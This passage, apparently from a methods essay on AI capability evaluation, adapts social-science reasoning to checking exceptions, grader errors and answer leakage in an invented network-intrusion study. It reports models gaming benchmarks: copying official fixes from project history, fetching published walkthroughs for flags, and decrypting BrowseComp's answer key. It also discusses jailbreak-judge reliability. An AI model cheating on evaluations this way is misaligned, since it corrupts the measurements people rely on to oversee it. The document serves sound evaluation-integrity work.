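Dion illustrates this with the economic historian Robert Fogel's work on American slavery. Economic arguments against slavery gained support in the 1850s, which economic historians regard as prosperous. Fogel found this puzzling because he thought such arguments needed a bad economy to succeed. He argued that general prosperity had masked a "hidden" depression among workers in the North, who may have been the decisive voters in that decade's political realignment. Dion argues that if Fogel had treated the 1850s as random variation, the importance of this depression would have remained unknown.

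Fogel's investigation found the equivalent of a misclassified absence in an AI run. The national figures seemed to show that the condition was missing, but it was present in the group that mattered, so the case did not refute the strict claim.

Investigation can also refute a claim. *A Tale of Two Cultures* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2006) describes a theory that China did better than India on key social indicators before 1980 because it had a higher income per head. A new measure showed that the two countries had been at similar levels of development, and researchers rejected the theory. As in the previous example, correcting one measurement changed the conclusion.

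Mahoney and Goertz compare qualitative researchers to detectives, who may drop a case against a suspect because of one airtight alibi, even when they have a lot of evidence. Qualitative researchers also give some facts much more weight than others. They try to explain why a particular case did not fit, even if the explanation never becomes part of their general theory. They also aim to eliminate measurement error case by case, because changing one case's score may be enough to overturn a theory.

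### Why researchers may leave it in the noise

According to Mahoney and Goertz, statistical researchers start by giving all observations equal weight and look for an overall pattern, aiming to estimate the average effect of a cause across a population. In an election study, for example, a candidate's gaffe may explain one surprising result, but it will not bias the estimate of incumbents' advantage unless gaffes are systematically related to incumbency. On this view, tracking down every gaffe wastes time that could be spent on findings that generalize.

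Mahoney and Goertz do not fault either practice, because each suits its own goal. An evaluator who wants to know how much exploit writing raises the success rate on average can count six exceptional runs as noise. An inability argument, however, depends on whether a system without that ability can succeed at all, which an average does not show.

Measurement error is another strong reason not to reject a suspected cause because of a single exception. Jasjeet Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) discusses John Stuart Mill's methods of finding causes by elimination, in which a researcher discards a suspected cause after one case where the effect occurs without it. This is valid only if there is no measurement error. Random error in either variable makes even a strict relationship look probabilistic in the data, so a bad record can lead the researcher to discard a real cause. Sekhon sees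 little benefit in assuming that a strict relationship underlies noisy data, since nobody can test the assumption, and he recommends comparing conditional probabilities instead.

Sekhon demonstrates this with a table by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who tested Skocpol's thesis on Latin America and measured foreign threat by defeat in war, with invasion or loss of territory. Only one of the table's three revolutions, Bolivia's in 1952, followed such a defeat within 20 years. Mexico's in 1910 and Nicaragua's in 1979 did not, so the thesis fails on these data as a claim of strict necessity. But a revolution followed one of the eight defeats, compared with roughly one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat, on Sekhon's most conservative count. The data may therefore support the weaker claim that foreign threat makes revolution more likely, although Sekhon says it is not obvious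 how to test whether the difference is statistically significant.

The weaker claim may well be true, but two of the three revolutions happened without the supposed requirement, so such a claim could not support an inability argument.

Sekhon's objection that strict necessity cannot be tested is also weaker for AI runs, because evaluators can repeat them. Evaluators can often find out whether a particular exception is real, even if they may never prove that no exception exists.

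Lieberson and Horwich's *Implication Analysis* warns more generally against relying on a few contrary results. Evidence that fails to support a theory does not show that the theory is false, because the data may be poor, or the researcher may have derived the wrong prediction or applied the theory outside its limits. If the theory is probabilistic, one or two contrary cases may also be too few to show that it is false. Lieberson and Horwich point out that the observations of the 1919 solar eclipse, which favoured Einstein's prediction over Newton's, did not settle the matter on their own. Scientists disputed and reinterpreted the results, and Einstein's theory prevailed partly because it also explained other facts, such as the motion of Mercury.

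One confirmed exception is enough to disprove a claim that a capability is strictly necessary, but until evaluators have confirmed it, the apparent exception may be the result of poor data.

The work of investigating exceptions is a weaker objection here than in much social research. In the invented evaluation, only six of the 1,200 runs are exceptions whose transcripts need close reading. A necessity claim that is close to strictly true will have few exceptions to inspect. If there are hundreds, evaluators can read a sample, and the claim is seriously in doubt unless most of the exceptions share a simple error.

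### The danger of explaining everything away

People who investigate exceptions to a claim they believe in may find an excuse for every one. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called one form of this "monster-barring". His example in *Proofs and Refutations* is Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), under which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A defender of the formula can reply that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron and change the definition to exclude it, but the formula then covers fewer solids than it seemed to.

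Skocpol's thesis shows how easily definitions can shift in the other direction. Geddes acknowledges that a broader definition of foreign threat might bring in Mexico and Nicaragua, but objects that it would also count dozens of countries that had no revolution as threatened. Dion replies that those additional cases are irrelevant to a claim of necessity. He is logically right, but this also means that broadening the condition does not immediately weaken the claim. Dion warns that later researchers may innocently define a condition so that every case meets it, and that almost any variable can become "necessary" this way.

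Evaluators could similarly widen "writing an exploit" to include any use of a weakness in the network. All six deviant successes might then conform, which would protect the first premise of the inability argument. But the separate test measured the narrower ability, so it would no longer support the second premise, that the five systems lack the capability.

According to Popper, defenders of a threatened theory can rescue it by adding a special assumption, altering a definition, or questioning either the reliability of the experimenter or the competence of the theoretician who derived the contradiction. He quotes the chemist Joseph Black, who wrote that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena". Popper would accept an additional assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test, and he would treat a theory with altered definitions as a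 new one, to be tested from the start. He still allows the assumption that a single unrepeatable measurement was an error, which he considers harmless.

Reviewers can therefore test an explanation by whether it has consequences they can check apart from the exception itself. If they suspect that the grader malfunctioned, they can grade the run again. But if they say that the system must have been able to write exploits because it got in, they have nothing further to check. Evaluators who accept that reasoning can reclassify every system that succeeds as having the capability, and then no result could count against the claim that the capability is necessary. They need evidence of the capability other than the success itself. Fogel's hidden depression is a better kind of explanation because historians can look for it in evidence about workers' lives that has nothing to do with votes.

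Reviewers also need to check some runs that support the claim, or they will correct only the errors that count against it. Lieberson and Horwich observe that when researchers lack clear rules for handling contradictory results, the outcome can depend on rhetorical skill and on what the investigator already believed. Evaluators can reduce this risk by writing down before the review what would count as an error and what they will do if an exception did not result from one.

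### When each policy is defensible

Counting exceptions as noise is defensible when the purpose is to estimate an average effect or describe which capability most successful attacks have used. It is also a reasonable fallback when the transcripts are gone and the system can no longer be run. Even then, evaluators need some reason to think the exceptions are random errors. Six exceptions spread over five systems could be scattered grading errors, but six from one system look more like something that system can do, or a mistake in its capability test.

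When a safety argument depends on strict necessity, evaluators should inspect every apparent exception if the number is manageable. A single real exception would disprove the claim that the system never succeeds without the capability, and the count alone cannot rule one out.

Inspection will sometimes be inconclusive, for example because the transcript has gaps or two careful reviewers disagree about what the system did. Such a run would not refute the claim by Popper's standard, but that does not justify deleting it as an error. Evaluators should report it as unresolved. While someone tries to reproduce the result, a developer can keep strict necessity as a working hypothesis but should not present it as established.

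## Selecting and reading the transcripts of deviant successes

Reviewers usually know which verdict would help their claim, and they choose which transcripts to open. Both can bias a review, however carefully they read. This order of work reduces the risk:

1. Fix the claim and the rules for excluding a run before reading anything.
2. List every deviant success.
3. Add a random sample of conforming successes and hide which runs are which.
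4. Have two people judge each transcript separately against written criteria.
5. Record each verdict together with the evidence that would have changed it.
6. Run the task again.

### Fixing the claim and listing the exceptions

The written claim should name the task, the capability threshold, and whether a separate test or the transcript is used to show that the capability was absent, since the two can disagree. Each exclusion rule should state what evidence is enough to exclude a run, and whether that run is then removed from the table or moved to another cell. The rules have to apply to every success, whether or not the system had the capability. Undecided runs stay among the exceptions, marked as unresolved.

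Schneider and Rohlfing (2013), in *Combining QCA and Process Tracing in Set-Theoretic Multi-Method Research*, show that whether a condition counts as necessary can depend on how it is defined. In their example of 61 cases of trade policy under Latin American governments, economic growth was present in 86% of the cases of gradual trade liberalization, which is below the usual standard of 0.90. When they combine growth with normal inflation into a "conducive economic environment", which is present if either one is, consistency rises to 0.92 and meets the standard.

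They justify the combination by treating growth and inflation as two signs of the same thing, which may be right for trade policy. By Popper's standard, evaluators who widened a capability like this after seeing the exceptions would be making a new claim. Three governments still liberalized with neither condition, and passing the consistency threshold does not explain why. *Realists and Idealists in QCA* argues that too many such cases should defeat a claim of necessity even when its consistency is high enough.

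Schneider and Rohlfing also accept that a case may be deviant because it never belonged in the population, or because the researchers set the threshold for the condition too high. Excluding the case or lowering the threshold can be legitimate. If researchers date their rules, an outsider can check whether the reason for a correction predates the exception.

In the invented example, the table contains six deviant successes. If the claim also covers what happens within each run, reviewers need to search the 194 conforming successes for runs in which a system that could write an exploit got in without writing one. A scanner can first mark the successes whose transcripts contain no exploit code. The list of deviant successes should include those from pilot runs and from runs that crashed after succeeding, because leaving them out also excludes exceptions to the claim.

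### Why reading only the exceptions favours the claim

A reader who finds an error in one of the six exceptions removes that case from the cell that contradicts the claim. Reviewing only these six cases cannot add exceptions, so it can only help the claim.

Suppose a fault in the invented test network gave half of all successes a shortcut, including three of the six exceptions. Readers who checked only the exceptions would remove those three, and consistency would rise from 0.97 to 194/197, or 0.985. If they checked all 200 successes, they would also remove 97 conforming ones, and consistency would stay at 97/100, or 0.97.

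Errors elsewhere in the table can hide exceptions. If the grader was wrong about 1% of the 494 failed runs by unable systems, there are about five more unlisted deviant successes. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found an error of this kind while testing automated readers for *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. One task accepted "blue" as the colour of a line but rejected "light blue". A mistake in the capability test could matter even more. If one of the seven able systems passed that test only because it remembered the answer, all its successes are exceptions, which would add 28 on average.

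The comparison sample should include successes by systems that have the capability thought necessary and some failures by systems that lack it. Someone who will not judge the runs should remove the systems' names and capability scores and shuffle the transcripts. Readers may still recognize a weak system from its style, so after each verdict they should guess whether the run was an exception. If they are right far more often than chance would predict, the reading was not blind.

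### How many transcripts to read

Let r be the share of transcripts that contain a certain flaw, and s the reader's sensitivity, the share of flawed transcripts in which the reader notices it. Each transcript then has a probability of r·s of producing a finding. If the transcripts are independent, the probability that n of them produce none is (1 − r·s)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the number of transcripts that a reader must go through without a finding to rule out a flaw rate of r or more with 95% confidence:

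n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r·s)

| Flaw rate to rule out | Reader notices every flaw | Reader notices 80% | Reader notices 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

Mohl and colleagues assume that people detect 80% of flaws and scanners detect 50%. For a 5% flaw rate, they round the number of transcripts needed to 75 for people and 120 for scanners. For a 2.5% rate, they ask for just over 199 scanner-read transcripts, but the formula gives 239, and 199 corresponds to a 3% rate. They also assume that someone checks every apparent flaw, so no false alarms remain. Runs of the same system tend to share flaws, so evaluators with only twelve systems may need more transcripts than the table lists.

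If reviewers found no flaw in a random sample of 75 conforming successes, that would be good evidence that fewer than 5% of all 194 contain it. But 5% of 194 is almost ten runs, and a claim of strict necessity is false if there is even one exception. If exactly one of the 194 were a hidden exception, the sample would include it 39% of the time, and a reader who detects 80% of exceptions would find it only 31% of the time. A random sample is adequate for comparing error rates between exceptions and conforming successes, but reviewers should read all 194 for a strict claim about what happens within each run.

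### Picking particular runs for comparison

Reviewers also need to understand how individual runs succeeded, and they can deliberately choose cases for this purpose. Schneider and Rohlfing's typical and deviant cases correspond to conforming and deviant successes. They recommend studying at least one typical case for each alternative condition in the claim, preferably one where the other conditions are absent, because otherwise it is hard to tell which condition contributed to the outcome. Only five of their 34 typical cases have only one condition present, three with growth and two with normal inflation.

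To learn how exploit writing leads to success, an evaluator should read a run in which the network had no other obvious way in. A reviewer looking for hidden exceptions should instead start with runs where there was another way in.

Schneider and Rohlfing advise pairing a typical case with a deviant one that differs from it as much as possible in the condition and as little as possible in the outcome. An evaluator could compare a deviant success with a run in which the best exploit writer reached the same part of the network. The point where the two transcripts diverge is a good place to look for a shortcut or substitute route.

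These rules apply only to necessity. Their later paper, *Case studies nested in fuzzy-set QCA on sufficiency* (2014), classes cases that have the condition but lack the outcome as deviant. In the invented example, those would be the 506 failures by able systems, which do not contradict necessity.

### Choosing between explanations of one transcript

A transcript often fits more than one explanation. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) describes two tests that can help decide between them, using names from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. A hoop test checks for evidence that must be present if a hypothesis is true, so failing it eliminates the hypothesis, but passing does not confirm it. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that could exist only if the hypothesis is true, so passing it confirms the hypothesis, but failing does not eliminate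 it.

Skocpol's work on revolutions contains a hoop test. She reasoned that strong peasant communities need some land and some freedom from landlords. East of the Elbe, Prussian peasants had at most tiny plots and worked under close supervision, so she concluded that they lacked such communities. Mahoney's example of a smoking gun is the mass of surviving records of French peasant revolts, which would not exist if the revolts had not happened.

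The five explanations for a deviant success can be tested in the same way. The table gives one test for each, using the invented intrusion task.

| Explanation | Reject it if (hoop test failed) | Accept it if (smoking-gun test passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader error | a second check confirms the intrusion | the final state of the network shows no intrusion |
| Leakage | no answer or shortcut was within the system's reach | the system opens the answer and then submits it |
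| Misclassified absence | the system cannot write such an exploit even with much more help | the system visibly writes a working exploit for an unfamiliar flaw |
| Hidden capability use | the recorded steps produce the result without an exploit | network logs reveal the system's own exploit, which the transcript does not show |
| Substitute route | every path to the result goes through an exploit | a replay of the recorded steps succeeds without an exploit, and the other explanations have failed |

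Some of these tests are hard to apply conclusively. Reviewers can rarely show that a model had no access to an answer, because it may have memorized the answer to a public task. Having access also doesn't prove that the model used the answer. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave models the solution, the models often worked through the task honestly, and some still failed.

Mohl and colleagues also found examples of strong and weak evidence. In one coding run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the explanatory comments. This is close to a smoking gun for leakage. In a cybersecurity run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key apparently remembered from training. The human grader and both scanners rated this only as a potential flaw, because using public knowledge may be fair. Mahoney calls evidence that points towards a hypothesis without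 settling it a "straw in the wind".

Passing a test counts for more when the evidence it requires is rare. Mahoney's example is the Indian state of Kerala, where women have relatively high rates of literacy and survival. These rates are necessary for women to have high status, and because they are unusual in India, finding them in Kerala makes it much more likely that women there have high status. If most Indian states had similar rates, passing the test would mean little.

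Let q be the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is false. Passing a hoop test multiplies the odds of the explanation by 1/q. A reader can estimate q with the help of the conforming successes in the blind sample, but not from the exceptions alone. Suppose that leakage would require the system to open a certain folder, and that it did so in a deviant success. If the system also opened the folder in 60 of 75 conforming successes, q is about 0.8 and the odds of leakage rise by only a quarter. If it did so in three of them, q is 0.04 and the odds rise 25-fold. Some of the conforming runs may also have involved leakage, in which case the true q is lower.

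A failed smoking-gun test can be informative too. If leakage leaves an unmistakable trace in 90% of the runs where it happens, the absence of that trace reduces the odds of leakage to a tenth of what they were. According to Rohlfing and Schneider (2014), the political scientist Andrew Bennett has argued that Bayesian reasoning of this kind is better than tests defined by necessity and sufficiency. They reply that the two approaches can be combined.

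### Verdicts and reruns

Two readers can catch more flaws than one reader can. If each notices 80% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, together they notice 96%, and 61 clean transcripts are enough to rule out a 5% flaw rate. In practice, both are likely to miss the same difficult cases. The readers should write down their verdicts before discussing them, because their disagreements show how clear the criteria are. Mohl and colleagues report that their graders often had reasonable disagreements about whether something counted as a flaw.

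A useful record gives the explanation, the passage that supports it, and the evidence that would change the verdict. For example, a reader might write that a run succeeded through leakage, and that the verdict would change if the system could still gain access without the leaked file. Evaluators can also use the record to decide which rerun to do.

Rerunning the task with the suspected fault removed is most informative when the system has succeeded several times. If it succeeded in 6 of 100 runs before the repair and in none of 100 afterwards, the fault was probably responsible, because a system that still had a 6% success rate would fail all 100 runs only 0.2% of the time. If it had succeeded only once in 100 runs, 100 failures after the repair would prove little, and the formula for sample sizes gives 299 as the number of runs needed.

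Evaluators should report the rerun alongside the original result, not in place of it. Otherwise they could remove any rare exception by running the task once more.

### What automated readers can do

Mohl and colleagues note that an evaluation can use between 100 million and a billion tokens (word fragments) per task, far more than people can read. They built scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks that a system can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each followed the same instructions to grade transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affected whether runs passed). A grade of 2 or more counted as a flag.

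Five people labelled a development set of 770 transcripts without seeing the scanner results. The team used these labels, along with runs containing planted flaws, to improve the instructions, and then froze them. For the final test, people labelled 742 transcripts. Each total is the sum of the counts for the four flaws, so it probably counts a transcript once for each flaw someone checked it for.

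Because flaws were rare, the team aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results to represent the full set. The table shows how many of the flaws that people identified were also flagged by each scanner.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Either scanner | Share of flags by either scanner that people upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
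| Success by guessing | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

Using both scanners finds more flaws, but people upheld only 37% of the combined flags for access to the answer. If deviant successes resembled this test set, a reviewer who excluded them just because a scanner flagged them would usually be wrong, and each mistake would remove evidence against the necessity claim.

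A scanner's sensitivity also determines how much evidence a lack of flags provides. The GPT-5.4 scanner would need 63 transcripts without a flag to rule out a 5% rate of successful guessing, while the Claude scanner would need 351 to rule out a 5% rate of broken tools.

The scanners' performance varied widely between benchmarks, though the team checked few transcripts from each. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the scanners wrongly flagged almost every run as having access to the answer, probably because the tasks require agents to look for information they are not supposed to have. The same problem is likely in evaluations of network intrusion. On Tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the GPT-5.4 scanner mistook ordinary customer messages for leaked answers, while the Claude scanner interpreted them correctly. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, the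 GPT-5.4 scanner often reported broken tools when setting up the software was part of the task.

The accuracy figures may be too favourable, since the people labelling the final test set could see the scanners' output. Some also rest on very few cases. People confirmed only ten instances of broken tools, so the 78% in the table has a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to measure sensitivity well, which could require screening 1,000 transcripts if 10% are flawed.

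Planting flaws is a less laborious way to estimate the sensitivity of both human readers and scanners. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) planted known forms of cheating in *ResearchGym*, a benchmark of AI research tasks, to test an agent they had built to audit logs and file changes after each run. Their GPT-5 research agent beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs, so one undetected cheat could have accounted for the positive result. But planted flaws may be too easy to find. Mohl and colleagues' scanners caught nearly every case in which the team had told a model to reveal that it had the answer, but a cheating model would seldom reveal this.

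Several tools now support this work. Mohl and colleagues used Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute as an open-source library for building scanners. Docent uses language models to search and summarize transcripts. According to Mohl and colleagues, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, whose leaderboard covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, used Docent to find a bug that leaked data to one of the agents.

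### An audit of 567 runs

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) describe a complete audit in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. They had AI agents write programs for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Each program specialized in one of 189 families of formulas, and the agents wrote three versions per family, for a total of 567 runs. The agents were not allowed to use the internet, where they might have found the test formulas, or to include an existing solver in their programs.

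Before the main experiment, the team used Docent on pilot runs to find unclear instructions and opportunities to cheat. Afterwards, an AI model searched every transcript for internet access, with help from a script that looked for network commands. It also searched every program for an existing solver. A second model reviewed the flags, and people checked every run that it judged to be cheating. Each search flagged four runs, with one run flagged by both, and people confirmed all seven. The team reran them, and an audit of the new runs found nothing.

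The audit applied the rules to all 567 runs, which avoided the bias of reading only those with surprising results. The rules were also narrow and easy to check, which may explain why people upheld every flag here but rejected most of those in Mohl and colleagues' study.

The audit provides much less evidence about the 560 unflagged runs, because people spot-checked only "several" of them. Even if the readers never missed a violation, the team would have had to check 59 of these runs at random and find no violations to rule out a violation rate of 5%. Replacing the seven invalid runs was reasonable in a study of program speed, but a review of deviant successes would have to keep the originals on record with the reason for excluding them.

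## Checking whether the success was real

A grader can pass a failed run, which is a false success, or reject a successful one, which is a false failure. If the system lacks the capability, a false success is wrongly counted as an exception, and a false failure causes a real exception to be missed.

### How a failed run gets a passing grade

Researchers have studied weak tests closely in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a patch (a change to the code), and the grader runs tests on it. The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to check their own solution, not to catch every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the program must convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tries only a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the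 conversion passed.

A grader may also give full credit for part of the work. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found passing patches that fixed a bug for only some permitted inputs. In an intrusion task, a system that reached the first of two machines might get the same grade as one that reached both.

When an AI model judges an answer, the wording can affect its verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges respond more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge, and that many supposedly successful attacks produced invented or useless instructions. Some models also give deceptive answers that sound harmful, which can fool a judge.

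Mohl and colleagues point out that a system can also succeed by guessing when a task has few possible answers. If the task is to name which of four machines holds a file, a system that guesses will pass a quarter of the time. A run that reaches the goal with a leaked answer is a separate problem, because the grader may have scored the result correctly.

### Why errors gather among the exceptions

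In the invented example, as calculated earlier, a grader that passes 1% of failed runs could account for about five of the six exceptions. Systems with the capability had about as many failed runs, so they would also receive about five false successes, but these would make up less than 3% of their 194 recorded successes. The same error rate distorts the results more for systems without the capability because they have so few real successes.

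A grader's overall precision, the share of recorded successes that are real, can be high even when most of the recorded successes by systems without the capability are false. With about 10 false successes among 200 recorded, overall precision is 95%, but it is 97% for systems with the capability and only about 17% for those without it.

If each failed run has a 1% chance of being wrongly scored as a success, 500 failed runs have a 38% chance of producing six or more false successes, so the six exceptions would be unsurprising even if strict necessity held. At an error rate of 0.1%, the probability falls to about one in 70,000. False successes are especially likely to mislead evaluators who ask only whether a system ever succeeded. At the 1% rate, a system that fails all of its 100 runs still has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success.

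This assumes that a failed run is equally likely to pass whichever system produced it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges had slightly more trouble with answers from smaller models, so judges might make more errors on weaker systems. But more capable systems probably come closer to the goal when they fail, and a weak test is more likely to pass a near miss than a clear failure.

### What audits of coding tests found

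Wang and colleagues checked 877 patches from three AI coding tools for false successes. The patches had passed SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original problem. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches turned out to be wrong. They also had an AI model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' solution. These tests showed that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently, which does not always mean that a patch is wrong. Of 77 such patches the researchers inspected by hand, 22 were certainly wrong, 4 were correct and 51 remained uncertain. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

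Yu and colleagues found more false successes by using GPT-5 to write plausible but wrong patches, and then to write tests that would reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. Tests from an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 (1%) of the same patches. An audit may therefore find few false successes just because its tests are weak. *UTBoost* also points out that errors in the program that reads the test results can produce a wrong grade even when the tests are sound.

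These percentages are shares of passing patches, but to interpret exceptions, an evaluator needs to know what share of failed attempts were wrongly scored as passes. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts at the 500 tasks. If the strengthened tests were right about every patch, 6,143 of those attempts really failed, and the original tests had passed 36% of them. At that rate, the invented evaluation would have recorded nearly 180 exceptions. Good coding agents probably produce many near misses, while a system that cannot get into a network usually fails more obviously. Evaluators should therefore measure the error rate on their own task, using failures by the kind of system that the claim is about.

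OpenAI examined difficult tasks and found mainly false failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted.

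Whether an audit finds false successes or false failures depends partly on which runs it inspects. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so its audit was unlikely to reveal many false successes, and the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The two studies of passing patches could not find correct patches that the original tests had rejected.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that some tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, were so strict that they rejected correct work, while others covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass. After an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Low coverage was the main problem the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with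 4.1% for the agents. An audit that relies on AI reviewers may therefore miss many of the tests that produce false successes.

### How a strict grader hides exceptions

Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, measured how many correct answers different graders missed. They tested LAMBDA, an AI data-analysis system, on 153 tasks that each had a single number as the answer. A human reviewer read every transcript and found that LAMBDA had answered 72 tasks correctly. A program that took the last number in the output as the answer recognized only 19 of those 72 (26%). A better method of locating the answer raised this to 62 (86%), and having an AI model recheck the rejected outputs raised it to 70 (97%).

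No grader passed any of the 81 wrong answers. At 95% confidence, the false-success rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would produce 18 false exceptions in 500 failed runs. The reviewer worked alone and could see some of the automated grades, which may have made the graders look more accurate than they were.

If evaluators know both error rates, they can estimate how many exceptions are real. Let N be the number of runs by systems without the capability, R the number of recorded successes among them, f the share of failed runs that the grader passes, and m the share of successful runs that it rejects. Then

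estimated real exceptions = (R − f·N) / (1 − f − m)

The table applies this to the six exceptions in 500 runs. The values of 14% and 74% for m come from Zheng and Hsu's better and worse programs.

| Failed runs that the grader passes (f) | Rejects no real successes | Rejects 14% of them | Rejects 74% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 7.0 | 23.1 |
| 0.5% | 3.5 | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

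So six recorded exceptions could correspond to one real exception or 23. The formula gives only an average and can't show which runs the grader got wrong.

It also assumes that the grader misses every kind of success equally often. But a grader is especially likely to miss success by a substitute route, because whoever wrote the test probably had the usual route in mind. The grader in the invented example therefore has to check whether the system got in, whatever method it used. If the grader required exploit code as proof of entry, no run could pass without exploit writing, and the necessity claim would be true by construction.

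### Judging harmful answers

Some harmful tasks produce only text, such as a set of instructions, so there is no final state for a program to inspect. Evaluators often have an AI model judge the text instead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this practice on answers that four open-weight models gave to 100 harmful requests, with and without techniques meant to overcome refusals. An automated judge had classed 6,642 of the answers as harmful, but human labellers agreed about only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The labellers saw only answers that the judge had classed as harmful, so the study measured false successes but not harmful answers the judge had missed.

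Even 22% may be too high for a safety argument. The labellers rated answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted partial compliance (3) as harmful. They assessed whether the model went along with the request, not whether its answer would work, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful.

A different judge can reverse the direction of the error. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated verdicts with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose models found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, though 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. Changing the judge could therefore create false exceptions or hide real ones.

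### Checking the six runs

Evaluators should first regrade the runs with a second method that is likely to fail in different ways. Zheng and Hsu pair a fixed program, which can extract only numbers that appear in the output, with an AI model that can interpret unusual wording. A second AI judge may add less. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict, and that each judge did much worse than usual on answers that the others had misjudged. The second method also needs checking. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to correct them.

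Requiring both graders to pass a run would remove most false successes. If each passes 1% of failed runs and their errors are independent, only one failed run in 10,000 would pass both. But if each also rejects 10% of real successes, requiring both to pass would reject 19% of them, which may include real exceptions. It is better to have a person decide the cases where the graders disagree. The regrading, like the transcript review, should cover all 200 recorded successes and a sample of the failures, not only the six exceptions.

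Evaluators can then open the saved final state of the test network and check, without the original grading program, whether the system gained the required access. They can also replay the recorded actions on fresh copies of the network, several times because some tests give different results on the same input. Wang and colleagues ran each of their new tests 20 times on both patches for this reason. A failed replay does not prove that the original success was false, because the original run may have depended on timing. A complete saved state that shows no access is much stronger evidence that the success was false.

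If the result is a plan or a set of instructions, an expert has to judge whether it would work, especially when testing it would be dangerous. The expert needs a written standard for how much of the task counts as success. Removing the system's own claims about how well it did also helps, because confident wording may influence people as well as AI judges. The expert should be free to answer "uncertain", as Wang and colleagues did for 51 of their 77 patches.

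In the invented example, these checks confirm five of the six successes and reject one. The task was to gain access to an inner machine, and the grading program searched the network log for a login entry with that machine's name. In the sixth run, the entry recorded a login attempt that the machine had refused. The saved state shows no access, and every replay ends in the same refusal. The evaluators correct the program and regrade all 1,200 runs, and no other verdict changes.

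The struck-out run now counts as a failure, leaving 5 exceptions and 495 failures among the systems recorded as unable to write exploits. Their success rate falls from 1.2% to 1.0%, and consistency rises from 0.970 to 0.975. The other five runs did reach the inner machine, but we can't tell how they got there just from knowing that they were graded correctly.

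## Checking whether the run had access to answers or shortcuts

Leakage could still explain the five remaining exceptions. Evaluators usually call the use of leaked answers and shortcuts cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. This definition doesn't require the model to intend to cheat, although the word suggests it. According to CAISI's *Background* to the post, a solution that violates the evaluator's intent harms the measurement, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

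### What each kind of leak leaves in the transcript

Using answers from files or the web leaves the clearest traces, because the system has to open the file or page. CAISI found that GPT-5 had fetched a published walkthrough of a challenge from Cybench, a set of past hacking-competition tasks. The model searched the page for text in the format of the flag (the secret string that proves success) and submitted what it found. In another case, agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study of AI agents attacking and defending simulated networks, could verify only 14 flags as legitimate after agents had looked up write-ups.

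Encrypting a benchmark's answers may not stop a model from reading them. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a question came from a benchmark, identified it as BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and found the decryption password in public code. It then decrypted all 1,266 answers.

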